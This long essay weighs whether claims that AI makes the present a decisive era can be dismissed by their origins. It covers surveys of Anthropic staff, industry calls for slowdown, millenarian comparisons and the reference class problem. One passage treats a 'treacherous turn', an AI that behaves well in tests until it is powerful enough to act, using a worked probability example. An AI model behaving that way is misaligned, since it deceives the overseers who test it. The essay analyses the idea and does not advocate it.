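Events happening now are much easier to picture than events in the distant past or future, so they seem more important. MacAskill calls this salience and gives it as a reason to distrust the feeling of living at the hinge of history. His example is Li Si, who advised the king of Qin in the third century BC, when Qin was the strongest of several rival Chinese states. Li Si urged the king to conquer the others immediately, calling it "the one moment in ten thousand ages." He said that conquering them now would be like sweeping dust off a kitchen stove, but that if the king waited, they would recover and form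 an alliance, and then nobody could ever conquer them.

Li Si's advice shows how such talk sounds, but it is a poor example of a mistake. The king took the advice, conquered his rivals by 221 BC, and became the first emperor of China. Emperors ruled there, with interruptions, until 1912. Li Si was wrong that the chance would never come again, since the Qin dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years and the Han soon reunited the country. But he was right that a great deal depended on what the king did next. He was probably dazzled by his own time, and as an ambitious adviser he also stood to gain. Even so, a courtier deciding whether to believe him would have done better to ask whether the other states were likely to form an alliance.

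Salience also can't explain why some people hold the decisive-era claim and others don't, because it affects everybody alive today, including people who think AI is overrated. At most it raises everyone's estimate of how important the present is.

### Confirmation bias and like-minded friends

MacAskill is also suspicious of people who, like him, want the world to do much more to prevent human extinction. It would suit them if others thought the risk was high, even if it was low, so they may overstate the case without realising. People who have reached a conclusion also tend to collect arguments for it instead of weighing both sides.

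This is more credible than most accusations of bias because MacAskill is accusing himself. But he has no figures on how strong the effect is, and the belief may cause the wish rather than result from it. Most people who want action on extinction presumably want it because they already thought the risk was serious.

An earlier version of MacAskill's argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), contains better signs of a group effect. He noticed that two views often went together in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. One is that the most important thing about our actions is how they affect the very long run. The other is that this is the most influential time ever, and he thought many of his acquaintances would give that a probability above 30 per cent. Neither view implies the other. Someone who cares about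 the distant future, for example, might easily think that the most influential time is still to come. When two independent beliefs occur together this often, people may have picked up both from their friends, or the group may attract people who already hold both. However, MacAskill was relying on his impression of people he knew, and he did not think that biases were enough to dismiss an argument outright.

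### What Anthropic's staff believe

Commercial interest and group influence should be strongest inside AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, August 2026) compared what Anthropic's staff and American adults expected from AI. It found that 91 per cent of the staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

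*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026, in Korean) describes how the two surveys' methods differed. Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own employees and did not weight their answers. Depending on the question, 12 to 21 per cent of the public answered "don't know", and the published percentages exclude them. Counting them would lower the 39 per cent to roughly 31 to 34 per cent of all the adults surveyed. Employees could not choose "don't know", but they could skip a question. These differences in method do not come close to explaining a gap of 52 points.

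People who make a living from AI may believe in it for that reason, but they also see more of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. When Sacher and colleagues asked people how much time AI saved them, 59 per cent of the company's staff said that it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26 per cent of American adults who used AI at work.

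The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This is some evidence against a salesman's bias, because a company that sells AI has reason to play down unemployment and its staff did not seem to do so. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI, not in how they reason about jobs. They wrote for Anthropic, so their conclusion deserves the same scrutiny as the staff's answers.

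These figures don't show whether employees expect a great deal from AI because of their experience with it or because they already did when they joined. People with high expectations of AI are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and once there they spend all day with others who agree. Measuring how much this matters would require questioning the same people before and after they joined, or comparing them with people who use AI just as heavily but have no stake in the company. The questions were also about AI's abilities, not how long its effects will last. A person could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still think that AI's effects will fade in time, as those of most inventions have.

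Morning Consult put the same questions to another 7,613 adults in late September, soon after the heads of the largest AI companies had called for a slowdown. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39 to 44 per cent, the biggest change on any question. Salience could explain the rise, but people may also have learned something from the news.

### Testing the strongest causal story

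The strongest of these explanations combines selection with self-interest. AI companies hire people who already expect AI to transform the world, then reward them for continuing to expect it. This explanation gets a mixed result on the four questions for testing an argument from origin.

Selection probably explains part of the 52-point gap, since it would be surprising if it had no effect, but nobody has measured how much. Selection is also an unreliable guide to whether the belief is true, because it would fill a company with believers whether or not AI was going to settle humanity's future. People who work with AI every day can judge fairly reliably what it can do now, but their experience is a poor guide to whether its effects will last for centuries.

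The story is much less successful at explaining support for the belief from outside Anthropic. In 1984 Parfit called the next few centuries the most important in history, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, seven years before Anthropic existed. Their reasons may be bad, but Anthropic's hiring policy did not produce them. The story does give good grounds for discounting the 91 per cent. If hardly any sceptics apply to AI companies, the staff would mostly be believers whether or not the belief is true, so their agreement has a Bayes factor close to 1. Anyone who relied on that agreement should go back to the credence that the other evidence supports.

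The last question is whether critics are open to the same treatment, and they are.

### Motives for dismissing the claim

Many people stand to gain if the public stays calm about AI. Companies want to sell it, investors want a return, and governments want economic growth. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it rare for the major companies to agree on something so critical, but noted that other forces were still pushing to accelerate. An investor who has borrowed heavily to build data centres has a motive to think regulation is unnecessary.

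People also tend to expect life to go on as normal. On average, American workers thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do 28 per cent of what they do at work, while Anthropic's staff said 75 per cent. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 16 per cent of adults expected that AI would never affect them significantly, and they may be right. People rely on this expectation because it is correct on almost every day of their lives, but it fails on the few days when something does change, and people can't use it to tell which days those are.

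Another motive is dislike of doomsayers. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) summed up that message as "please shut up" and described AI leaders as a growing political liability. The Issues & Insights editorial board was tired of hearing "countless predictions" of disaster, and may have been annoyed as well as unconvinced.

A critic may have any of these motives and still be right. Heaven doubts that machines of general human ability are coming, and checking whether he is right means looking at the machines. His defenders can fairly say this if they accept the same defence of Bostrom.

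### When can one bias be shown to dominate?

Scott Alexander (2019), in *Caution On Bias Arguments*, argues that this kind of stalemate is normal. He says he could be accused of a conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man, or of a liberal bias because he is a college-educated atheist Jewish psychiatrist in San Francisco. People might support moon colonies because they grew up on science fiction, or oppose them because they dislike new technology. One can nearly always name a bias on each side, and people notice the ones that affect their opponents.

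Alexander also points out that the people with most at stake are often the best informed. A teacher arguing against a pay cut for teachers has more to lose than a plumber who disagrees, but probably also knows more about teaching. We are tempted to call such people biased when they disagree with us and experienced when they agree. Anthropic's staff are in the teacher's position, as are the economists and engineers at other companies who think the danger is exaggerated.

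He still thinks that accusations of bias are sometimes fair, and three of his exceptions are relevant here. An accusation is fair if it tells people something they didn't know, such as that a drug's manufacturer paid for the study showing that it works, but everyone already knows that AI companies make money from AI. It is also fair if the bias can be measured. The 91 per cent doesn't measure bias, because it counts everyone who holds the belief, whatever their reasons. Finally, an accusation is fair if a less biased source is available, as when independent laboratories have tested the same drug.

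For AI, the closest thing to an independent check may be forecasters with no stake in the industry. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought some of these forecasters together with people worried about AI, 22 participants in all. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mainly "superforecasters" with excellent records on other questions, put it at 0.12 per cent.

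The two groups worked together to find questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point. If the concerned experts had never heard a good objection, or the sceptics had never heard the case properly, weeks of discussion should have brought them closer.

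The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as through extinction or a major fall in population, at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40. People who could not bear to think about disaster would be unlikely to say 30 per cent. Most of the disagreement seems to be about how soon such harm could happen, and neither fear nor complacency explains that very well. The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence about anybody else.

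To show that one bias dominates, a critic would need to compare people who have the same evidence but different motives, or to find that one side's past forecasts were consistently wrong in the same direction. Naming another motive doesn't help, because the other side can always name one too.

### Warnings for and against interest

In 2026, the heads of AI companies began asking governments to restrain them, which made their motives harder to judge. On 12 September, the four biggest companies all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described their new position as safety over growth, "even at a cost". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported in December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

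Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. In September, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) had already accused the companies of trying to form a cartel.

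These accusations are plausible. Companies in a race must each spend enormous sums to keep up, and all of them would save money by slowing down together. A large company can also afford audits more easily than a small rival can. On the other hand, the pause would apply to whichever company has the strongest new model, and companies seeking easier business conditions do not usually ask for a regulator that could stop their products. The plan fits both readings, and Amodei may sincerely believe in the danger while also expecting the rules to suit Anthropic.

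If Sacks is right about the motive, that is a good reason to examine the plan for hidden advantages and perhaps rewrite it. It is a reason to doubt the danger only for someone whose main evidence of danger was that the companies seemed worried. The accusation is also hard to reconcile with Mueller's earlier one, from 2025, that companies promote the idea of AGI because it is good for business. A critic may think that the companies' interests have changed. But if promoting AI and asking for limits on it both count as signs of self-interest, neither is much evidence of it.

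Public statements are also weak evidence of what people believe. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* adds in its headline that nobody seems willing to slow down. A company that asks for a law loses nothing until the law passes. The same is partly true of the employees in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), who asked the government for tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. Their request could hurt their employers, but they kept their jobs.

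*AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. A rough calculation shows why this matters for judging sincerity. Suppose your credence that a person is sincere starts at 50 per cent. If warnings bring attention and money, perhaps 90 per cent of sincere people would give one, and 60 per cent of insincere people. The Bayes factor is 1.5, so a warning raises your credence to 60 per cent. If giving the warning means losing a good job, far fewer people will do it, say 30 per cent of the sincere and 3 per cent of the insincere. The Bayes factor is then 10, and a warning raises your credence to 91 per cent.

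The numbers are invented, and real cases are more complicated. People who resign often keep shares they have already earned, and some gain an audience or a new career. Still, a resignation makes it much less likely that the speaker is only trying to sell something.

Coxon's resignation is much weaker evidence that he is right than that he is sincere. People have given up far more than a job for beliefs that turned out to be false. He might have been frightened by what he saw at Anthropic or by colleagues who were already frightened, and he could have resigned sincerely in either case.

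## Which likenesses to millenarian movements count as evidence against a claim?

Many people who gave up more than a job for a false belief were expecting the world to end. Critics of AI warnings think the people issuing them resemble those believers, and in some ways the critics are right. Whether this counts against the warnings depends on which likenesses the critics have found.

### The comparison at its strongest

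In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski imagines robed visitors who say that a UFO will reach Earth in two years. They argue so well that after an hour he is convinced, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and experience suggests that they are a cult. He calls the belief behind AI warnings a religion and thinks the warnings deserve similar suspicion. In his account, believers imagine building something all-knowing and all-powerful, "functionally identical with God", that will be either kind or a devil. A kind one could end death and even resurrect the dead. Believers also think the fate of the world depends on acting now, and he adds that "of course, they need money!"

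Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. His examples include Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expect people to move their minds into machines. Geraci traces this hope to Christian ideas that remain strong in America even among people who have left their churches. He has also written that he is describing the hope without taking a side on whether it is right.

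Beth Singler found hope at a two-day conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome suffering and death. Speakers there looked forward to new kinds of bodies and a future among the stars. When she suggested that their search for an ultimate moral truth sounded religious, they strongly denied it. She found despair on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded for people who want to reason better. In 2010 a member called Roko argued there that a future superintelligence might torment everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped build it. Singler sees anxiety behind both the hope and the despair. She thinks such prophecies contain moral criticism of the present, which people will miss if they ask only whether the prophecies come true.

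For a few people, the comparison to religion is literally true. Greg Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered for the worship of a "Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in 2021, then announced in 2023 that he was reviving it with a "couple thousand people".

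### One test for three kinds of likeness

Some of these likenesses concern the content of the belief, which is that a great change is imminent, total and final. Others concern the social form of the movement, such as its leaders, urgency, appeals for money and idea of an elect who will be saved. The rest concern the method by which people reach and keep the belief. Millenarian movements often rely on revelation and authority, and explain away whatever seems to refute their beliefs.

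We can test each likeness by asking whether a true warning would be about as likely to have it as a false one. If so, its Bayes factor is close to 1, and finding it has very little effect on the probability that the warning is true.

If 95 per cent of true warnings about vast dangers and 98 per cent of false ones sound urgent, someone who gives a warning a 20 per cent chance of being true should lower that to about 19.5 per cent on noticing its urgency. If defenders refuse to let anything count against 10 per cent of true warnings and 50 per cent of false ones, noticing such a refusal should lower the same 20 per cent to below 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that one likeness can be much stronger evidence than another because it is much more common among false warnings than among true ones.

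### Imminent, total and final

A claim has the same content whether it is true or false, so its content alone has a Bayes factor of exactly 1. For example, the claim that AI will settle humanity's long-run future is equally sweeping either way. Content can still affect the prior, because claims of this kind may seldom come true, but a critic has to examine the record of earlier claims to find out how often they have.

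Cegłowski himself gives an example of a sweeping danger that deserved attention. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. That disaster would have been imminent, total and final. He calls it "a legitimate concern", and the physicists addressed it by calculating that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. In his view, they could be confident because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody understands minds that well. That lack of understanding is a reason to be less sure of any conclusion about superintelligence, including that it is harmless.

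Cegłowski imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook to Isaac Newton, who was an alchemist. Newton would read that people can turn other metals into gold, that every star transforms elements in the same way, and that two handfuls of an artificial metal can blow up a city. Cegłowski admits that parts of modern physics would sound to an alchemist like "pure mysticism". These claims are true, so sounding mystical is weak evidence that a claim is false.

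Similar content counts as evidence against a claim when it includes predictions the claim doesn't need. Cegłowski says that anyone persuaded by AI risk must also accept tiny all-purpose machines, uploaded minds and the conquest of the galaxy. Each added prediction makes it less likely that all of them are true. But an AI could take control from humanity without any of these things. Geraci's three features also fit Kurzweil much better than they fit someone who expects AI to kill everybody.

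### Leaders, donors and the elect

Anyone who believed in a near and total danger would be in a hurry and would need money to study or prevent it. Urgency and fundraising therefore follow from the content of the warning, and a critic who lists them alongside the danger itself is counting one likeness three times. Having leaders is no more informative, because nearly every movement has them, including the ones that turned out to be right.

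The idea that only an elect will be saved is more suspicious. Many millenarian movements teach that people will be saved because they believe. An asteroid would kill believers and sceptics alike, so a prophecy that spares only believers looks like a recruiting device. Most warnings of extinction by AI make no exception for believers. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks that by default AI would kill everyone, including him.

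Roko's argument is the clear exception, because it threatens people who have heard of the machine and do nothing to help. Singler and some of the forum's own members compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are infinite. Others suspected it was a way to raise money for AI research. But Yudkowsky banned the subject rather than preaching it. Epstein reports him saying that it had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Epstein treats the argument's believers as a larger and more influential community than Levandowski's church, but he doesn't say how many there were.

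Thelot looks for an elect, a chosen few who will be saved, among the enthusiasts, and expects that technologies for uploading minds or leaving the planet would save only those who can afford them. That is a serious worry about justice, but the unfairness of such a future would not make it less likely.

Singler also discusses effective altruists' pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income, and likens it to a tithe. The pledge lets donors choose whichever organisations they think will do the most good. It would be more worrying if they were told to give everything to the person issuing the warning.

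### Revelation, refutation and authority

A likeness in method matters most, because people's method determines whether they would have believed something different if the facts had been different. People who rely on a revelation would believe the same thing whether or not it was true. Learning that they relied on one is undercutting evidence, which removes a reason to believe the claim without showing that the claim is false. Learning that a laboratory decided a test result by tossing a coin would have the same effect.

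AI-risk advocates generally give reasons rather than appeal to revelation. Cegłowski shows this himself by breaking Bostrom's argument into six premises, including that the brain is an ordinary physical object, that minds much more intelligent than ours are possible, and that an AI would want to improve itself. He then gives eleven objections. For instance, he doubts that a complex mind would have simple goals, and observes that AI was succeeding because of enormous amounts of data, not because programs were redesigning themselves. These may be good objections, but he could make them only because Bostrom gave reasons that other people can examine.

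It is harder to judge whether a claim is immune to refutation. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because in 2016 it was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". A claim that nobody can test yet is different from one whose defenders explain away every test. The worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's project did look for tests that could change their minds, but they and the sceptics found few strong ones due by 2030. Both views are therefore hard to refute for now.

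One part of the argument about AI does make it easy to explain away evidence. Thelot mentions a "treacherous turn", in which a machine pretends to be harmless until it is powerful enough to act. This isn't absurd, since people do the same. But a defender may be tempted to count both bad and good behaviour in a test as evidence of danger, treating the good behaviour as cunning. Under the rules of probability, if bad behaviour makes danger more likely, good behaviour must make it less likely.

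Suppose your credence that a machine is dangerous is 20 per cent. You think a dangerous machine would misbehave in a test 40 per cent of the time, because it often pretends to be safe, and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. Your credence should rise to 50 per cent if the machine misbehaves and fall to about 14 per cent if it behaves well. If you had thought dangerous machines were bad at pretending and misbehaved 90 per cent of the time, good behaviour would have lowered your credence to below 3 per cent. The possibility of deception makes good behaviour less reassuring, but good behaviour is evidence of danger only if dangerous machines behave well more often than safe ones, in which case bad behaviour would be evidence of safety.

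Many people who worry about AI rely on the authority of researchers, and Epstein calls Yudkowsky "a kind of prophetic hero" to several groups. Deferring to specialists is reasonable when they have a good record on the question, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. But Singler found that LessWrong members answer each other's essays with very long threads of criticism and counter-argument, and people don't usually respond to a prophet that way. Yudkowsky's ban looks more like the act of a religious leader, although he said the reason was harm to readers, not disloyalty.

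Cegłowski makes a more damaging accusation about method, that enthusiasts admire each other more for having more "outlandish" ideas. A community like that would come to believe strange things whether or not they were true. He offers little evidence beyond Kurzweil's expectation of living for ever, but the accusation would be worth investigating, because a real danger would not by itself lead people to admire outlandish ideas.

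### Does a religious ancestry discredit a modern idea?

Some critics add that AI warnings resemble prophecy because they descend from it. German philosophers long argued over a similar accusation. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was a secular version of the Jewish and Christian expectation that history would end in fulfilment. The ancient Greeks had thought that history moved in cycles and had no comparable idea of a goal. Many scholars concluded that progress was a disguised religious idea and that there was no independent reason to believe in it.

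In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, first published in German in 1966, Hans Blumenberg (1983) asked what it would take to prove that a modern idea is a secularized religious one. "Secularization" had long meant taking property from the church. Anyone who accuses modern thinkers of taking an idea should therefore be able to identify the idea, show that it rightfully belonged to the church, and show that somebody took it.

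Blumenberg thought nobody had done this for progress. Christians expected "an event breaking into history" from outside, whereas believers in progress project into the future something already under way. By the time the idea of progress appeared, Christians also felt more dread than hope about the end. He found likelier origins in early modern science and literature. Astronomers had become more accurate by comparing observations made far apart in time, researchers began to see knowledge as the work of many generations, and writers stopped treating the ancients as models that nobody could surpass.

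He accepted that Christianity had an influence, since it had taught people to ask about the meaning of history as a whole, and modern thinkers felt obliged to answer. So they stretched a modest idea, that people can keep improving some things, into a law that history must improve everything. Something similar may have happened with AI. A forecast that machines will do most human work is a claim about technology. If someone adds that all of history has been leading up to this, a religious inheritance may explain the addition, but the forecast could still be correct.

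Löwith replied in a 1968 review, which Juan Torbidoni translates and defends in *Secularization, a valid category?* (2020). Löwith had claimed only that biblical prophecy and Christian hope created "a horizon of questions" in which belief in progress became possible. He doubted that what comes from outside history can be cleanly separated from what develops within it, since secularising an idea moves it from one to the other. He also thought legitimacy was a matter for property law, not the history of ideas. He rejected the belief in human perfectibility because he thought human nature stays the same, an objection that would apply wherever the belief came from.

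Neither philosopher offers much support for refuting an idea by its origins alone. Chemistry grew out of alchemy, and that doesn't count against it. An idea's origins matter if people find it convincing because of an inherited expectation rather than the reasons they give. That may be true of some people who hope for immortality in a machine. It is harder to argue this about people who fear extinction, because their idea has a different history.

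Thomas Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, traces that idea to the Enlightenment and to three new fields of study. People learned about past catastrophes from geology, came to see humanity as one vulnerable species through the study of populations, and could assess remote dangers using probability theory. Before then, most people assumed that the universe would always contain as much value as possible. Edmond Halley, for example, speculated that the shock of a comet could destroy all living things, but thought this had happened several times already and that the world had been repopulated each time. In the nineteenth century the geologist Charles Lyell still believed the iguanodon might one day return to the woods, but by the late 1850s he accepted in his notebooks that the law of extinction must be "the same for Man & Animals".

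Moynihan says that apocalypse "secures a sense of an ending", while extinction is "the ending of sense". In a religious apocalypse, God judges the world and history turns out to have had a purpose. After extinction, nobody is left for whom anything could have a purpose. In Futures Podcast's *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, he dates worry about natural extinction to about 1750. Serious worry that humanity might destroy itself began only around 1900 and grew after each world war.

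This makes it implausible that fear of extinction is simply the Last Judgment without God. But the distinction does not apply to predictions of a machine-made paradise or of value lock-in. The prospect of extinction can also give meaning to the lives of people who believe they are among the few who can prevent it. Cegłowski calls this "comic-book ethics", and it could well influence how important they think their work is.

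### Why trust climate warnings and not AI warnings?

A student of philosophy and religion has used these likenesses to argue that effective altruists should prioritise climate change over AI. The student was responding to the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated in *The Precipice* that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years and climate change a 0.1 per cent chance. An existential catastrophe means extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

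Because predictions of the end have such a bad record, the student reasoned, anyone making a new one must explain how it differs and why that makes it credible. Climate scientists can do so. In a review of 17 climate model projections published between 1970 and 2000, all 17 correctly showed warming and 10 matched the observed rate. Climate scientists also describe a process in which more greenhouse gas causes more warming, and they can already observe that relationship. AI researchers, by contrast, had often promised too much, and some now predicted an event, a sudden break with all previous history like the one many evangelical Christians expect.

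Blumenberg draws a similar contrast between a process and an event, but his version favours the AI researchers, because a superintelligent machine would come out of the ordinary work of companies and laboratories, not from outside history. Suddenness does not distinguish false warnings from true ones either, since earthquakes are sudden and a nuclear explosion is an ordinary physical process that repeats itself extremely fast. AI could also do its damage slowly. The student worried about this, as companies hand more and more decisions to automated systems that pursue only profit.

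Effective altruists who replied found other weaknesses. One, who had worked on climate for almost ten years, said that environmentalism also has strong apocalyptic tendencies, and that scholars such as Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky had compared parts of it with religious sects. The same person thought the student had compared the records unfairly, since many intermediate predictions about both temperature and the speed of AI progress had come true, and the final catastrophe had not happened in either case. Another doubted that most climate scientists predict human extinction. If they don't, their successful predictions support a smaller claim than the one Ord was assessing.

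Someone else asked whether the man who proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, when it was only a theory and long before temperatures rose, was more like a prophet than a scientist. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists took almost a century to detect them. These examples show that a good theory can justify a prediction before there is any record of success. They do not show that the theory behind AI warnings is that good, and its predictions are certainly less precise than Einstein's.

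After hearing that AI had recently advanced faster than forecasters expected, the student agreed that this made the risk somewhat more credible, but still would not rank AI above climate change until a machine with general intelligence existed.

The student's point about method still holds despite these replies. Climate scientists have a physical theory whose numerical predictions they have checked for decades. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have nothing comparable, so their estimates deserve less confidence. But that alone does not mean that the true figure is lower. The student was 95 per cent sure that the religious parallels exist but uncertain how much they should count. For the parallels alone to lower Ord's estimate from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, they would have to be about 111 times as common in false warnings as in true ones, and urgency, leaders and the prospect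 of total disaster are nowhere near that much more common in false ones.

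## What do past failed predictions of a decisive age show?

Resemblance to old prophecies would matter much more if nearly all of those prophecies had failed, and many critics believe that all of them did. In the 2010 LessWrong post *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a member called taw argued for taking the outside view of the singularity, which meant judging it by how similar beliefs had fared. According to taw, beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, were a huge class with a "consistent 0% success rate". Promises of eternal life had done just as badly, which taw held against cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Predictions that relied on technology nobody was close to building had perhaps done slightly better. Taw invited readers who thought the singularity likely to name a class in which such things usually happen.

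The post doesn't list these beliefs or say how many there were. Even without a list, we know that no prophecy of the world ending on a certain date has come true. But "a new world" is vaguer, so the 0 per cent depends partly on what a critic counts as one. Someone in 1780 who predicted that machines would change how nearly everybody lived and worked would have been right. In the comments, taw set aside some past transformations because they had been gradual, and another member observed that people still eat wheat, marry, fight and live under governments. But AI could settle humanity's long-run future gradually, even if people kept doing all of those things.

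### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky answered by putting taw's scepticism in the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", which he said also had a success rate of zero. He called this kind of argument reference class tennis, because either side can answer any class with another that supports the opposite conclusion. He wrote that when people forecast twenty years ahead, choosing one class out of a hundred is "assuming your conclusion, whatever it may be".

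He developed the point in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, starting with the experiments that gave the outside view its good reputation. Psychologists asked some people to describe where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and on average these people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others, who only had to say when they would finish, expected to do so four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to complete their essays ten days before the deadline but completed them one day before, as they said they had with earlier work. All these people would have made better forecasts by relying on when they had finished in the past instead of on their plans.

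Yudkowsky accepts the results of the experiments on shopping and homework but thinks they apply only when a new case is about as similar to past cases as those are to each other. A student's next essay meets this condition, and whatever delayed her earlier essays will probably delay this one. A self-improving AI is much less like the invention of farming, or the prophecies of Daniel, than one essay is like another. Comparing it to them is reasoning by analogy, which the experiments don't support.

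The same objection applies to the reference class that Yudkowsky would choose if he had to pick one. Its two members are the origin of life and the arrival of human design after billions of years of evolution, and it suggests that anyone who expects things to carry on much as before will look foolish. He said he would rather reason about causes than argue from reference classes, and he accepted that this gives only weak, vague predictions.

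One commenter, Larks, defended the outside view by citing some of its long-range successes. People have repeatedly feared that coal, food or oil was about to run out and end economic growth, yet growth has continued at 2 or 3 per cent a year. Pundits regularly announce that one party has a permanent hold on power, and then it loses. Yudkowsky suspected that Larks had picked these cases because they turned out the same as last time. He asked what the record would have led people to expect about aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, the moon landing or the internet, none of which had a record of its own before it first happened.

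### Every case belongs to many classes

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. In the nineteenth century John Venn asked how likely it was that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and to the class of people with consumption (tuberculosis), who at that time died much sooner. The figures for both classes may be accurate, but that doesn't settle which of them gives Smith's chances. Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But each added detail leaves fewer people in the class, and if we include everything we know about Smith, it contains only him.

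In a well-known 2007 paper, Alan Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects people who define probability as frequency and also, in some form, those who think of probabilities as physical tendencies or reasonable degrees of belief. He proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. For example, Smith's chance of reaching sixty-one has one value given that he is an Englishman of fifty, and another given that he also has tuberculosis. He may have no chance of reaching sixty-one that is independent of such conditions.

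On this view, "the base rate is zero" is incomplete unless it names a reference class. The rate may be zero among people who announced a new world. Anyone who also knows that engineers made the announcement, about a machine that partly exists, needs the rate among similar announcements, and taw's class does not provide it. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, such as an insurer, but cannot solve it for an individual case, which is what the decisive-era claim is.

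Some reference classes are still better than others. Roko, a member of LessWrong, suggested that reference classes work because things that look alike tend to share hidden features, and those features determine what happens to them. A class is therefore useful to the extent that its visible feature goes with the causes that matter. Another member, Rolf Andreassen, moved cryonics from taw's class of false promises to one with heart transplants, as a way of reviving people whom doctors would once have given up for dead. He then criticised his own suggestion because all his examples concerned the heart, which is basically a pump, and the brain works very differently.

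### Coffee and the atom

When a critic picks a single unfounded fear, instead of a class of fears, as evidence that AI is safe, the example has a Bayes factor of practically 1. Everyone already knew that some fears come to nothing, and such fears would exist whether or not AI was dangerous, so a critic who looked for one would certainly find it. Some critics argue, for example, that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. Overpopulation and global cooling are often used the same way. A fear drawn at random from a complete list would be slightly stronger evidence. Anyone can also reply with tobacco or leaded petrol, which people feared too little.

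People who worry about AI tell a story with the same defect. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Less than a day later, Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the episode to warn against being sure that superintelligence is impossible. It shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible. But experts have also said that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, and they have been right. To learn more from Rutherford's mistake, we would have to know how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. The coffee story needs a similar figure for how often fears turn out to be wrong, and without these figures each story refutes only people who claim to be certain.

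The coffee story is also poor history. Kings objected to coffee houses because their subjects met there to talk politics and might plot revolution. This worry was justified, because people who met in coffee houses helped bring about the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and the French Revolution a century later.

Other warnings that now sound silly may also have been correct by the standards of the people who gave them. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king predicts that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop exercising their memories. Few people today can recite an epic poem, and most don't consider that a loss. Later generations grow up with the values that a change helped to produce, so they see the warning as a false alarm. This would be especially likely after a value lock-in, since people born into it would probably approve of the locked-in values.

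Some past predictions of a decisive age did fail. People who announced the date of the Last Judgment were wrong by their own standards as well as ours, and the loss of the old skills of memory did not permanently determine humanity's future. But a critic listing failed predictions should check what each person predicted before deciding that it did not happen.

### Counting true and false alarms

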